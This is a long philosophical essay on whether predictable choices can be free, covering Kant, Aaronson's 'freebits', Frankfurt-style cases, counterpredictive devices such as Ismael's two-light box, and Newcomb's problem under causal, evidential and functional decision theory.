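In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant appears to agree that a predictable choice can be free. He writes that if we had enough insight into a man's character to know his smallest motives, and knew every outside occasion that could affect them, we could calculate his future conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse" and still maintain that he is free.

Kant's reasons are nothing like Hume's. He argues that the past is no longer in my power, that every act in time is the necessary result of what came before it, and that I am therefore never free at the moment when I act. This is close to the consequence argument, which appeared about two centuries later. He rejected the reply that an act is free if its causes lie inside the person, calling it a "wretched subterfuge". If inner causes were enough, our freedom would be no better than that of a clock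 or a mechanical turnspit, which runs by itself once someone has wound it up. The inner causes had earlier causes of their own, and those are no longer in the person's power.

Kant defended free will by arguing that time belongs only to how things appear to us. The thief we observe is part of a chain of causes, and his theft was bound to happen. But the same man as a "thing in itself" is not in time, so nothing comes before his decisions. This self produces the whole series of his acts and the character they reveal. Kant concluded that the thief could have left the theft undone. A forecaster who calculates his conduct like an eclipse is predicting only appearances, not the self that is free. Boethius had made a similar argument to reconcile foreknowledge with free will, but he placed God, rather than the person, outside time.

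Hume and Mill think that causes of the right kind leave a person free, while Kant thinks that no causes in time do. If time were real in itself, he says, freedom "could not be saved", and he would have had to agree with van Inwagen. His solution cannot be tested, because it relies on a timeless self that nobody can observe, and an oracle's success or failure would not be evidence for or against such a self. It also makes a thief's timeless self responsible for the past that determines the theft, including the weather that led his ancestors to settle where they did, which is hard to believe. Kant conceded that his solution involved great difficulty, and asked whether anyone had an easier one.

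### What 99% and 60% would mean

Real forecasters make mistakes, so suppose the machine is right on 99 mornings out of 100. The facts at midnight might always leave a 1% chance that you choose the other drink. Or they might determine every choice, while the machine occasionally misses a detail, such as an empty tea caddy. Hume compares a peasant, who says only that a clock doesn't always go right, with a clockmaker, who finds the grain of dust in the works. The machine's accuracy is the same under both explanations, but only if the facts leave that 1% chance could you have poured the other drink with everything beforehand exactly as it was.

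We can conclude even less from a 60% success rate. Each choice might be a 60:40 chance. One choice in five might be completely settled and the rest as open as fair coin tosses, which also gives 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Or every choice might be settled, but the machine lacks most of the facts that settle them. If determinism takes away freedom, it does so just as thoroughly when the predictions are poor. The accuracy sets only a minimum for how much earlier facts settle.

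On the strict reading of "could have done otherwise", neither 99% nor 60% rules out freedom, because one open possibility is enough. But that can make freedom too easy to attain. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, imagines that your reasons cause your decisions with a probability of 0.999999 instead of 1. He calls this "Humeanism with a smidge of irrelevant indeterminism". The one-in-a-million chance that your reasons won't cause your decision does nothing to put you in charge of it. Balaguer defends a libertarian kind of freedom, and he thinks indeterminism helps only if it occurs in the right place.

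For him the right place is a "torn decision", in which you have reasons for several options, feel that none is best, and have to decide anyway. Suppose the institution you dream of working at offers you a job in a city you hate, and after a week of deliberation you are still torn when the deadline arrives. If the job were instead in a city you loved, at three times your present salary, you would *want* your reasons to determine that you accept. An oracle could then predict your acceptance with certainty simply because you are sane. But if it could also predict your torn decisions with certainty, something other than your conscious reasons would be determining them.

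Ralph is completely torn between chocolate and apple pie. If nothing outside his conscious thought tips the balance, each has a probability of 0.5, and no forecaster can expect to be right more than half the time. If unconscious influences make it 0.8 to 0.2, they have partly determined his choice, and the best forecaster will be right 80% of the time. At 99%, almost nothing is left for Ralph to settle. Balaguer claims only that some torn decisions are fully open, so a forecaster who predicted most of them well would not refute him.

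Aaronson agrees that it matters which choices the machine gets right. The head of General Motors will almost certainly not turn up to work naked tomorrow, and nobody thinks he is less free for that. Aaronson suspects that a machine that foresaw most people's dinners, films and socks but regularly missed their life-altering decisions would shake their sense of freedom only slightly. He also thinks it matters how far ahead the machine predicts, because a full minute leaves time for deliberation, whereas a prediction made a tenth of a second ahead may only have caught a reflex. He thinks doing better than chance, the standard in the bet about which side of the bed you get out of, is far too low a bar, because nobody could have a stable character without being somewhat predictable.

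### Exact odds

Suppose the machine prints the odds of each drink, 70% tea and 30% coffee, instead of naming the one you will choose. Over the years the odds prove exactly right, and no further information about you would improve them. Aaronson argues that people should not find this a relief, although many would because you might still have coffee on any given morning.

His main comparison is with a radioactive nucleus. Physicists can't predict when it will decay, but they can state the exact probability that it will decay in any given period, and nobody calls the nucleus free. He then considers a robot that uses nuclear decays as its source of random numbers. If somebody replaced the nuclei with a computer program that imitates them, and changed nothing else, it would be strange to say that the robot had lost its free will. So he concludes that perfect forecasts and exact probabilities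 either both conflict with free will or both leave it intact.

He thinks a different sort of uncertainty could matter, the kind that nobody has a reliable way to quantify. It is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Almost everyone would agree on the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from today, but not on the chance that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Programmers treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A bug that appears only when a random number generator returns 3456 will hardly ever cause trouble, but one that appears when the user types 3456 is much more serious, because the user might care about that very input.

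Aaronson argues that an event could be undetermined without following any definite odds. He calls this property "Knightian freedom" and regards it as necessary for free will, though he doesn't claim it is sufficient. He uses it to answer the old dilemma that every event is either determined or random, and so not free either way.

Some people reject the category. They say you can find anyone's probability for life on Mars by seeing which bets he accepts. Aaronson replies that this works only if a rational person must be willing to take one side or the other of every bet, and there seems to be no reason why he must. Even if everyone had such a number, people could start from different ones, and there would be no reason to think any of them was the true one.

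Balaguer, one of the writers Aaronson names as mistaken, can resist the comparison with the nucleus. If you are torn between chocolate and vanilla at eight tonight, and nothing has settled which you will order, some undetermined event will settle it. Assuming that decisions are physical events in the brain, Balaguer holds that this event is your decision, not something that happens to you before you choose. The nucleus has no reasons and isn't choosing anything, so it is no surprise that its exact odds don't make it free.

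The consequence argument also reaches a weaker conclusion if the distant past fixes only the probabilities of our choices, though Aaronson thinks this would make no essential difference. If the past and the laws entail only that you have a 70% chance of pouring tea, the argument shows that you have no choice about the 70% chance, but not that you have no choice about pouring the tea. Exact odds may still raise doubts about whether you are the source of the choice, but they don't threaten your ability to do otherwise.

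### Where unquantifiable uncertainty might come from

If Aaronson is right, it matters whether anything in the brain is impossible for anyone to assign probabilities to, however good their technology. The only possible source of this uncertainty he finds in current physics is our ignorance of the exact state in which the universe began.

Ordinary information can't make a choice unpredictable, because a good enough scanner could copy it. But according to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring a quantum bit gives you one bit of information and destroys the rest. Aaronson therefore supposes that some quantum bits, which he calls "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could discover even the odds governing them without disturbing them. A freebit might reach a brain as a photon. If an electron absorbed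 it, a few molecules near a sodium channel could move slightly differently, causing the channel to open and the neuron to fire. After a chain of further effects, the person could make a different decision.

In Aaronson's account, a photon can make a choice free only if it is very old. If it came from a laser in the next room, a forecaster could measure the laser and work out the odds. Radiation left over from the early universe is an obvious candidate, but Aaronson doubts that it can be the only source. It was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a forecaster might be able to work out the odds from the hot gas that emitted it. Also, people working in a deep mine, shielded from the radiation, would apparently not be free while they were underground.

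On this picture, the consequence argument goes wrong at its first step. Whether a dinosaur kicked a certain stone is a "macrofact", which anyone could have checked without disturbing anything, and nobody has a choice about it now. The quantum state of one undisturbed photon at the time is a "microfact", and Aaronson suggests that your choice today may help settle which of many possible microscopic pasts was the actual one. He allows such backward influence only on facts that have left no trace, so nobody could use it to send a message or create a paradox. He remains sceptical of the whole idea, but counts it in its favour that it could be shown to be false. Physicists could do this by showing that every quantum state that matters to the brain comes from some source like the laser.

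One objection to Aaronson's view comes from the late physicist Victor Stenger, who claimed that the universe was so hot at the Big Bang that its state must have been essentially random, with no interesting information in it. Aaronson replies that disorder has been increasing ever since, so the beginning must have been highly ordered in some way that physicists don't yet understand. Another objection is that the weather would be free as well. Aaronson answers that a butterfly may change whether Shanghai has a storm next year, but if the odds of one were 23%, they will stay close to 23%. But in a brain, one neuron about to fire might change the odds of a decision completely.

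The objection Aaronson takes most seriously involves a gerbil. A computer runs a program that converses as well as a person, and whenever the program can't decide between two options, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If unquantifiable uncertainty is what makes room for freedom, the program has that room while the gerbil is connected and loses it when someone pulls out the cable, as if the gerbil were a magic amulet. Aaronson replies that you could swap in another gerbil and still have the same program, whereas in a brain the source of uncertainty may be so mixed up with thinking that nobody could replace it without changing the person.

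That may be true, but it only explains why the noise is hard to remove, not why a decision would be more your own because nobody can assign probabilities to the noise. If your torn decision depended on a photon from the early universe, it would be harder to predict, but your reasons for each option would be the same.

### The sign that Black needs

Frankfurt-style cases, the basis of the best-known argument that a free act needs no alternative, also involve a forecaster. The neurosurgeon Black needs a prior sign of how Jones will vote, such as a blush or a pattern of brain activity, to know whether to intervene. A device that reads this sign is a limited kind of oracle.

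Kane and Widerker's dilemma turns on how reliable this oracle is. If a blush guarantees that Jones will decide for Clinton, the example assumes that his decision is determined, which an incompatibilist thinks would make it unfree. If people who blush decide for Clinton only 99% of the time, Jones can blush, so that Black doesn't intervene, and still decide for Bush.

Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma by saying that nobody has to begin by assuming that Jones is responsible. Black's device plays no part in what Jones does, so if Jones isn't responsible, the reason must be something about how his decision came about, not his lack of an alternative. This is a fair point against someone who objects to determinism only because it removes alternatives. It doesn't answer anyone who thinks determinism also puts the source of the act outside the person.

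Other philosophers have tried to construct cases that don't rely on a sign predicting the decision. Alfred Mele and David Robb describe a process that Black starts in Bob's brain an hour in advance. It will make Bob decide to steal a car at a certain moment unless he decides to do so on his own at that same moment. Bob does decide on his own, and Black never needs to predict this, so the case doesn't depend on an oracle's accuracy. Critics doubt that Black's process and Bob's own deliberation could coincide like this without one of them settling the decision beforehand.

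Derk Pereboom's example uses a different kind of sign. Joe is tempted to cheat on his taxes, and his psychology allows him to decide against it only if he first pays a certain amount of attention to the moral reasons. Paying that much attention is up to him, but it wouldn't guarantee that he stayed honest. A device in his head will make him cheat if it detects that much attention. He never pays it, and he cheats without the device intervening. The device doesn't have to predict Joe's decision, because it only needs to recognise a precondition for honesty. Joe could have paid more attention, but Pereboom points out that this alone wouldn't have kept him from wrongdoing. He concludes that alternatives are not what makes Joe responsible. Pereboom is still an incompatibilist, because he thinks responsibility depends on where an act comes from. He would therefore be much more troubled by a machine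 that worked out Joe's fraud from the state of the world before Joe was born than by the device.

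## Can the oracle tell you its prediction and still be right?

Until now, you have opened your neighbour's envelope only after pouring your drink. Suppose that one morning you open it first. If the card reads "tea", you make coffee, and if it reads "coffee", you make tea. The oracle therefore cannot give you a card that correctly predicts your drink, however much it knows about you and your kitchen.

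Many people would see this as evidence of free will. But two bulbs, two buttons and some wire can do the same thing.

### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red one. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is a counterpredictive device, meaning a machine or person that receives a prediction of its own act and does the opposite.

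The box is easy to build in a deterministic world. You could wire the green button to the red bulb and the red button to the green bulb, or write a short program that prints 0 when you type 1 and 1 when you type 0. Pressing the green button then inevitably lights the red bulb. Even if the oracle examines every wire, it will be wrong every time it has to press the button for the light it expects to see. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines offering someone a $10,000 bet for $1 on a switch that works this way, a bet they would be sure to lose.

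If f(x) is the light that flashes when the oracle announces x, the announcement is correct only if f(x) = x. Such an x is called a fixed point. Ismael's box has no fixed point, because f(green) = red and f(red) = green. Other boxes have one or more.

| Type of box | f(green) | f(red) | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Red | Green | None |
| Indifferent, with a dead pair of buttons | Green | Green | "Green" |
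| Compliant | Green | Red | Both |

The oracle needs to know how the indifferent box works to predict it correctly. It can be right about the compliant box without knowing anything, just as a fortune-teller is always right if her customers do whatever she foretells.

A person can lack a fixed point without being spiteful. Chris Leong's *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* describes a choice between two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. The Yankees are going to win tonight. Suppose that if a gambler hears she will win her bet, she backs the Red Sox for the bigger prize and loses. If she hears she will lose, she plays safe with the Yankees and wins. The oracle can't truthfully tell her that she will win or that she will lose. But one commenter pointed out that it could announce that the Yankees will win, because her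 bet has no effect on the game.

### Forecasts that survive publication

Most people who hear a forecast aren't trying to make it false, but they may still react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast, x, of a candidate's share of the vote, and because some voters like to be on the winning side, her actual share is 0.4 + 0.3x. If he publishes 50%, she gets 55%. If he anticipates this and publishes 55%, she gets 56.5%. His published forecast comes true if x = 0.4 + 0.3x, which gives x = 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1%.

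In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will still be correct after it is announced whenever the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The reason is simple when there is only one number to predict. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. So as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Because the result never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point.

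The pollster must also know how voters will react, and their reaction must not jump as the forecast changes. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that a jump is quite likely at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 54% if people expected her to lose, but 8% of all voters would desert her if a forecast showed her winning. Any forecast of 50% or less would give her 54%, and any higher forecast would give her 46%, so no published forecast could be right. If only 2% of voters would desert her, a forecast of 52% would come true.

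Ismael's box can only jump between red and green, with no colour in between. An oracle that may announce odds can do better against a different box. Suppose this box flashes green with probability 1 − p whenever the oracle announces that the probability of green is p. Then an announcement of 50% is correct. Scriven thought that a contrary person could falsify statistical predictions just as easily as definite ones. If you tell her that she will pick from a group of options r% of the time, she can pick from it (100 − r)% of the time. But this doesn't work when r is 50. To defeat that forecast too, she needs a reaction that jumps, such as picking from the group every time.

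### From Popper to the book of life

Simon's result was a side issue for Scriven, whose main claim was that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. Karl Popper had argued for something similar in 1950. According to *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024), Popper used Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, about truths that a formal system cannot prove, to argue that no physical predictor can predict all of its own future. He concluded that even the world of classical physics is indeterministic, and he thought indeterminism was necessary but not sufficient for free will. His conclusion about physics seems too strong, because an alarm clock can't predict when it will ring, but its mechanism may still determine that it rings at seven.

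In Scriven's version, nobody has to announce the prediction. Imagine a woman who cares more about escaping prediction than about any difference between her options. She knows everything the predictor knows about her, and she can do the same calculations before she has to choose. If the predictor's data imply that she will choose tea, she works this out and chooses coffee. Scriven concluded that the data must either contain something false or imply no particular choice.

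He did not think this refuted determinism, only the idea that determinism makes everything predictable. Something causes her choice, and we may be able to explain it exactly afterwards. He also concluded that psychologists will never know enough to predict all the behaviour of other psychologists, and that God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our power to defy it.

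Scriven called that power "free will" and offered to demonstrate it. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. There is an even chance that the guess matches what an omniscient predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, and he has never been unable to turn the other way, so he can defy either prediction. He accepted that his argument also applies to computers, since anyone can program one to do the opposite of what is predicted.

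In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) point out a gap in the proof: the predictor and the woman both need time to finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more either does, the more the other has to do. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once. Without that assumption, he shows only that for any predictor there could be someone who outwits him. It doesn't follow that someone could outwit every predictor, just as there is a number larger than any number you name but no number larger than all of them.

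Lewis and Richardson are right about secret predictions, and on their account a choice like hers is predictable in principle. But their objection doesn't help an oracle that has to press a button. The box needs no time to work out the prediction, because the oracle supplies it. Reversing its answer before pressing wouldn't help the oracle either, because the box responds to the oracle's final answer.

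In 1968 Alvin Goldman defended the possibility of announced predictions by imagining a "book of life" that correctly records everything a person will ever do, including reading the book. He suggested that in some deterministic worlds the person could read it without making it false. For example, it might say that he will read until midnight, and he might find it so interesting that he does. Every entry he reads before acting has to be a fixed point, so such a book would require remarkable luck, and nobody could write one for a reader as contrary as Ismael's box. Still, Goldman's example shows that reading a prediction doesn't always give you a reason to defy it.

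### Predicting from inside the world

Discussion of the puzzle faded in the 1970s. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived it in 2010 by distinguishing a predictor inside the universe from an observer outside it who affects nothing. If the laws and the initial state of the universe determine that the oracle will press the green button and that the red light will then flash, the observer can work out both events. The oracle, however, is right only if the button it presses matches the light that follows. Determinism settles both events, but the laws don't guarantee that they match.

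This also shows where Scriven's proof went too far, since the data may imply the woman's choice even if neither she nor the predictor can use them to state it correctly. Rummens and Cuypers argued that people in a deterministic world can have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, and suggested that this might matter to compatibilists.

As Takács describes the later debate, Victor Gijsbers traced the puzzle instead to Turing's result that no test can always tell which programs stop. Turing's proof works much like the box. If a perfect tester existed, you could write a program that asks the tester whether that program will stop, then does the opposite of the answer. Gijsbers inferred that even an observer outside the world would fail if it had to use a method of calculation that the contrary system could also carry out. This is true of a tester that must handle every program.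 But anyone can see which light the box will flash once the oracle has pressed a button, so it is hard to believe that Turing's theorem explains the simple case. Rummens replied along these lines.

Takács's argument centers on the impossibility of predicting oneself. In the example, Peter has complete data about his brain, and a computer uses them to show him what he will decide. The prediction is correct until he reads it, but reading it changes his brain, so the prediction "can immediately become obsolete". Takács concludes that nobody can predict their own future decisions with certainty, and that this refutes "scientific determinism", the view that someone inside the world could in principle calculate every event. Like Popper, Takács considers this necessary for free will.

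The argument shows that a correct prediction isn't guaranteed, not that it is impossible. Reading the screen might leave Peter's decision as it was, just as a pollster's forecast of 57.1% can still be right after it is published. If the screen says that he will visit his mother on Sunday, he may think "of course" and go. Takács also assumes that a free act is one that no predictor could calculate in advance. Most compatibilists would reject this assumption, and a free but predictable visit to one's mother seems to be a counterexample.

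### Earman's rocket

Under determinism, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes everything that happens later. Ismael asks why this doesn't guarantee that there could be an oracle inside the world. She approaches the question through a rocket, imagined by the philosopher of physics John Earman, that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor on the rocket detects the returning probe. If the rocket fires, the sensor has already detected the probe and turned on the switch, so the rocket doesn't fire. If it doesn't fire, there is no probe to detect, so the switch stays off and the rocket fires.

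The story needn't be contradictory, because the sensor might fail or the probe might get lost, just as a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather might slip on a banana peel. But something would have to go wrong every time, however carefully the engineers built the rocket. The early universe would have to contain the causes of all these accidents.

The oracle and the box have the same structure. Suppose that at 11:59 the oracle had information that, given the laws, guaranteed which light would flash at noon. Pressing a button would send its prediction to a machine designed to make that prediction false. We might accept that time machines require prearranged accidents, but ordinary deterministic physics doesn't, and anybody can build the box. Ismael concludes that no oracle inside the world could have had such information at 11:59.

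### Why no list of facts is enough

Her explanation begins with Newton's physics. Suppose the oracle has a list of every event it knows of up to 11:59, perhaps including the position of every atom in the building. These events and the laws don't guarantee that the red light will flash at noon, because you could add something to the list that contradicts nothing on it, such as a cannonball about to come through the window. The list fixes what happens at noon only if we add that it is complete. Ismael argues that the oracle could never be in a position to know this by collecting facts, because each new fact is about something that exists, which doesn't rule out there being something else.

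Special relativity makes it easier to say which facts matter. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect the box at noon only if light from it could reach the box by then. All such events make up the past light cone of the box at noon. This region is bigger than the past light cone of the oracle at 11:59, because light has had another minute to travel. For example, sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth. If a flare erupts on the Sun at 11:51:10 by our clocks, it could affect the box at about 11:59:30, but the oracle could not have known about it at 11:59.

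Ismael rejects the natural view that the flare has already happened and the news just hasn't arrived. In relativity, when no signal could pass between two events, neither comes first in any absolute sense. To some fast-moving observers, the flare erupts after the oracle has pressed the button. So in her view the flare isn't part of a settled past at 11:59, and the box's causal past never contains everything needed to determine the flash a full minute before it happens.

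Determinism survives if "earlier facts" means the complete state of the universe at some time. Ismael calls this Laplacean determinism, after Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle. She rejects what she calls causal determinism, the view that earlier events alone necessitate each event. Many people substitute the events in somebody's past for the complete state of the universe without noticing the difference.

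Still, the missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Flares hardly ever affect boxes in basements. If a timer controlled the lights, an engineer could announce at 11:59 which one would flash at noon and almost certainly be right. If Ismael's buttons controlled them instead, the engineer's announcements would always be wrong, although she would know just as much about the Sun. Her prediction would now be a cause of the event it predicts. Ismael calls this interference, and it is the other half of Ismael's answer. To say which light will flash, the oracle must first predict its own announcement, and whichever light it plans to announce, its calculation shows that the other one will flash.

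### What if the oracle guesses?

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the oracle could correctly guess the complete state of the world without knowing it. If it then calculated correctly and announced the result, the box would still prove it wrong, so limits on knowledge can't explain the failure. In his example, Avi has made an educated guess at the laws and at the state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a contrary box, calculate from her guess what it will do, and feed in the answer. If Avi believes he will succeed, she should become sure that her guess is wrong, even though the state she guessed at is in the past. She would therefore have a reason to placate him.

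Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael defended in 2016 and later gave up. It relies on a view that goes back to Hume, on which the laws of nature are just summaries of everything that ever happens, so they don't make anything happen. The prediction and the flash are among the events that the laws summarise, so a contrary box ensures that the predictor has the summary wrong. Dorst compares this with guessing a melody by playing a note on the same piano, which changes the melody. He admits that the solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, so it is incompatible with a block universe. Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele have used the same view of laws against van Inwagen's consequence argument, because it is less obvious that we have no choice about the laws if our acts help to make them what they are.

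In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) think the impossibility needs no explanation, because it is just a matter of logic. This seems the better answer. Avi's guess describes a past state of the world that also led her to make the guess and led Trey to build the box. For her to be right, the state must be a fixed point, meaning that it leads her to guess that very state. Nothing guarantees that such a state exists, and if Trey carries out his plan without a mistake, none does. Learning about his box tells her something about the past that produced both the box and her guess, but the box doesn't act backward in time to make her guess wrong.

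### Is defying a prediction free will?

Ismael argues that the power to defy predictions is closely connected with freedom. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), a chapter of her book on physics and freedom, she holds that this power is compatible with determinism. Her later paper adds an account of decisions. A computer asked "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" can't answer truthfully. But if it is asked "What are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct, so it can display whichever answer it ranks highest. Ismael thinks deciding is similar. Other people need evidence about whether you will decide on tea, but you settle the matter by deciding. She thinks that settling the matter this way, along with your power to defy any prediction you hear, explains why we think we are free and captures the sense in which we are.

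Ismael also claims that nothing in the past fixes your decision until you make it. An incompatibilist can reply that the flare on the Sun may not be in your past yet, but by Ismael's own account you can't affect any event your signals can't reach, so you have no choice about it. Van Inwagen could therefore replace his premise about the dinosaurs with one about everything outside your control, wherever it is. His argument doesn't depend on whether an oracle could collect all those facts.

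Defiance also doesn't show that you could have acted differently with everything up to the moment of choice exactly the same. You made coffee because the card read "tea", and you would have made tea if it had read "coffee", but then the card would have been different. The box also responds differently to different cards, and nobody thinks it could have flashed green after someone pressed the green button.

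Being contrary can make you easier to control. A parent who wants a three-year-old to eat his peas may say, "I bet you won't eat those." If the child always does the opposite of what people predict, the parent can get him to do something by predicting that he won't. A free person would sometimes let a prediction come true. If an oracle tells you that you will return a wallet you found, keeping it just to prove the oracle wrong would be a strange way to show your freedom.

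It matters more whether you can defy a prediction when you have a good reason to. If the agoraphobic Luke reads that he will stay indoors all day, he may want desperately to prove the card wrong and still be unable to leave. The two-light box defies predictions, but it lacks the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require, because it flashes the opposite light whether or not there is a reason to. Ismael notes that a more sophisticated machine could weigh a prediction against its other aims and defy it only when doing so served those aims, even in a deterministic world. A compatibilist would have to take such a machine's freedom more seriously, while van Inwagen would say the same about it as he does about people.

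## What should you choose when the oracle has already predicted you?

The Being in Newcomb's problem doesn't tell you its prediction, so you can't set out to defy it. You know only that it is very good at predicting choices and has already decided whether to put the million in the closed box. Should you take only that box, or the other $1,000 as well?

### Two good arguments

Suppose the Being correctly predicts a fraction p of the people who take one box, and about the same fraction of those who take both. If you take only the closed box, you get the million whenever the Being is right, for an average of p × $1,000,000. If you take both, you get $1,000 for certain, plus the million whenever the Being is wrong, for an average of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two averages are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, which gives p = 0.5005. Anyone who goes by the averages should therefore take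 one box even if the Being's predictions are barely better than chance.

For a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put the average winnings at $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But a predictor can be right 90% of the time without producing these averages. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who says "both" about everybody is that accurate. He never puts in the million, so the few who take one box get nothing. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that even if 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, it doesn't follow that he was right about 90% of those who take one box, which is the figure the calculation needs.

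The argument for taking both boxes doesn't rely on the averages. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more, so philosophers say that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one. In Gallow's version, with the evil genius and the brain scan, the sealed envelope is yours to keep and you only decide whether to hand the genius £1,000, which makes paying sound mad.

Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, though. A student might reason that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she would rather have spent the week at the beach than revising, so she goes to the beach. But revising affects whether she passes. One-boxers suspect a similar mistake in the argument for taking both boxes, and they can describe the problem so that neither choice dominates.

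| | The Being is right | The Being is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the Being is right 90% of the time whatever you take, the left-hand column matters most, and there one box wins easily.

Nozick argued that a link between your act and the state of the world should affect your decision only if the act influences that state. He imagined Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inherited disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but becoming one would be evidence that he is Stu's son and will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be absurd for Joe to take up athletics for that reason, since his choice can't change who his father was.

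Joe's case isn't quite like Newcomb's problem, as Nozick admitted in a footnote. Joe already knows that he would prefer academic life. That should worry him as much as choosing it would, so becoming an athlete against his inclinations shouldn't reassure him. For the gene to be like the Being, it would have to affect only people's final decisions, not their preferences. Such a gene would be strange, which may be why many people who agree about Joe still want to take one box.

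### Judging an act by its effects or by what it indicates

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, so on this theory Joe should become an academic and you should take both boxes. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be that you had done it, so on this theory you should take one box, because that would be excellent news about what is inside. A third view, functional decision theory, developed largely on the forum LessWrong. According to *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post there, it also favors one box, because you are choosing what your way of deciding will produce, and the Being has modelled that same way of deciding.

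Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* offers a purer test of the first two theories. You may take the left box or the right box. If the predictor expected you to take the left one, he put $100 in both, and if he expected you to take the right one, he put $10 in both. Taking the left box is better news, so evidential decision theory recommends it and would even have you pay up to $90 for it. But suppose you are watching a friend choose and can see into the boxes. Whether both hold $100 or both hold $10, she would get the same amount from the right box for free, so paying for the left one wastes money. Gallow thinks we want the left box because we confuse control over what we should believe about the money with control over the money.

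One-boxers can reply that a two-boxer has trouble saying what he is trying to achieve. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes someone who has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet picked them up. He expects to get $1,000. He can't say he is doing it to get as much money as possible, because he agrees that if he takes one box he will probably get a million. He can say only that he wants more than he *would* get if he took one. The paper argues that this aim makes sense only if it leads to one he can state without "would". For instance, a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done, and who thinks the rival would have made a million, can aim to make more than a million. The two-boxer has no such aim.

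The two-boxer wants the $1,000 in the open box, and he will get it only by taking both boxes. The one-boxer will call this a silly thing to want when people who leave it behind are so much richer. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they think the Being gave those people a better box to begin with, and that anyone with the same box could have had another $1,000.

### How the oracle knows

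All this assumes that the Being worked out its prediction from earlier facts. The theories give different advice about other oracles.

| How the Being knows | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forecasts from earlier facts | Both boxes | One box, if p is above 0.5005 | One box, if the forecast works through your reasoning |
| It sees you choose | One box | One box | One box |
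| It runs a copy of you | One box, unless you are sure you aren't the copy | One box | One box |

If the oracle is a forecaster, its accuracy makes no difference under causal decision theory. Your choice today can't alter last night's brain scan, so the theory recommends taking both boxes even if the scanner is right 99.9% of the time. Functional decision theory's advice depends on what the scanner looks for. If the scan is detailed enough to follow how you will think about the boxes, your way of thinking determines both the prediction and the choice, which gives you a reason to take one box. If the scanner only looks for a gene that most one-boxers carry, it hasn't modelled your thinking, and that reason no longer applies. Evidential decision theory still recommends one box, because taking it suggests that you have the gene.

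If the oracle sees you choose, the million is there because you took one box, so the three theories agree. Nozick saw no puzzle in this case either. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to believe that the Being can see the future to take one box. Let q be the chance that the money depends on what you take, either because the Being foresees it perfectly or because it is a cheat who fills the box afterwards. Taking one box gains you $999,000 if the money depends on your choice and loses you $1,000 if it doesn't. So you should take one box if q × $999,000 is more than (1 − q) × $1,000, that is, if q is above one in a thousand. If you began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the Being can see the future, and it then correctly called ten fair coin tosses, q would rise just above that threshold.

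Schmidtz and Wright come to a similar conclusion. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the closed one. If they couldn't rule out such influence, and knew only that one-boxers average $900,000, they would take one. If the closed box then became transparent, they would go back to taking both. I suspect many two-boxers picture the problem as if they could already see inside.

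A Being that runs a copy of you can also turn a causal decision theorist into a one-boxer. If you might be the copy, and you want the real person to have the money, your choice may be what causes the Being to put the million in. If you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the original, taking one box has an even chance of producing $1,000,000, and taking both has an even chance of producing an extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist who is sure of being the original should still take both, because the copy has already chosen. Functional decision theory recommends the same choice whichever you are, because both run the same procedure. The narrator of Leslie's story about a mirror-image universe has a similar thought when he meets his double, and wonders whether he has "twice the power" he seemed to have.

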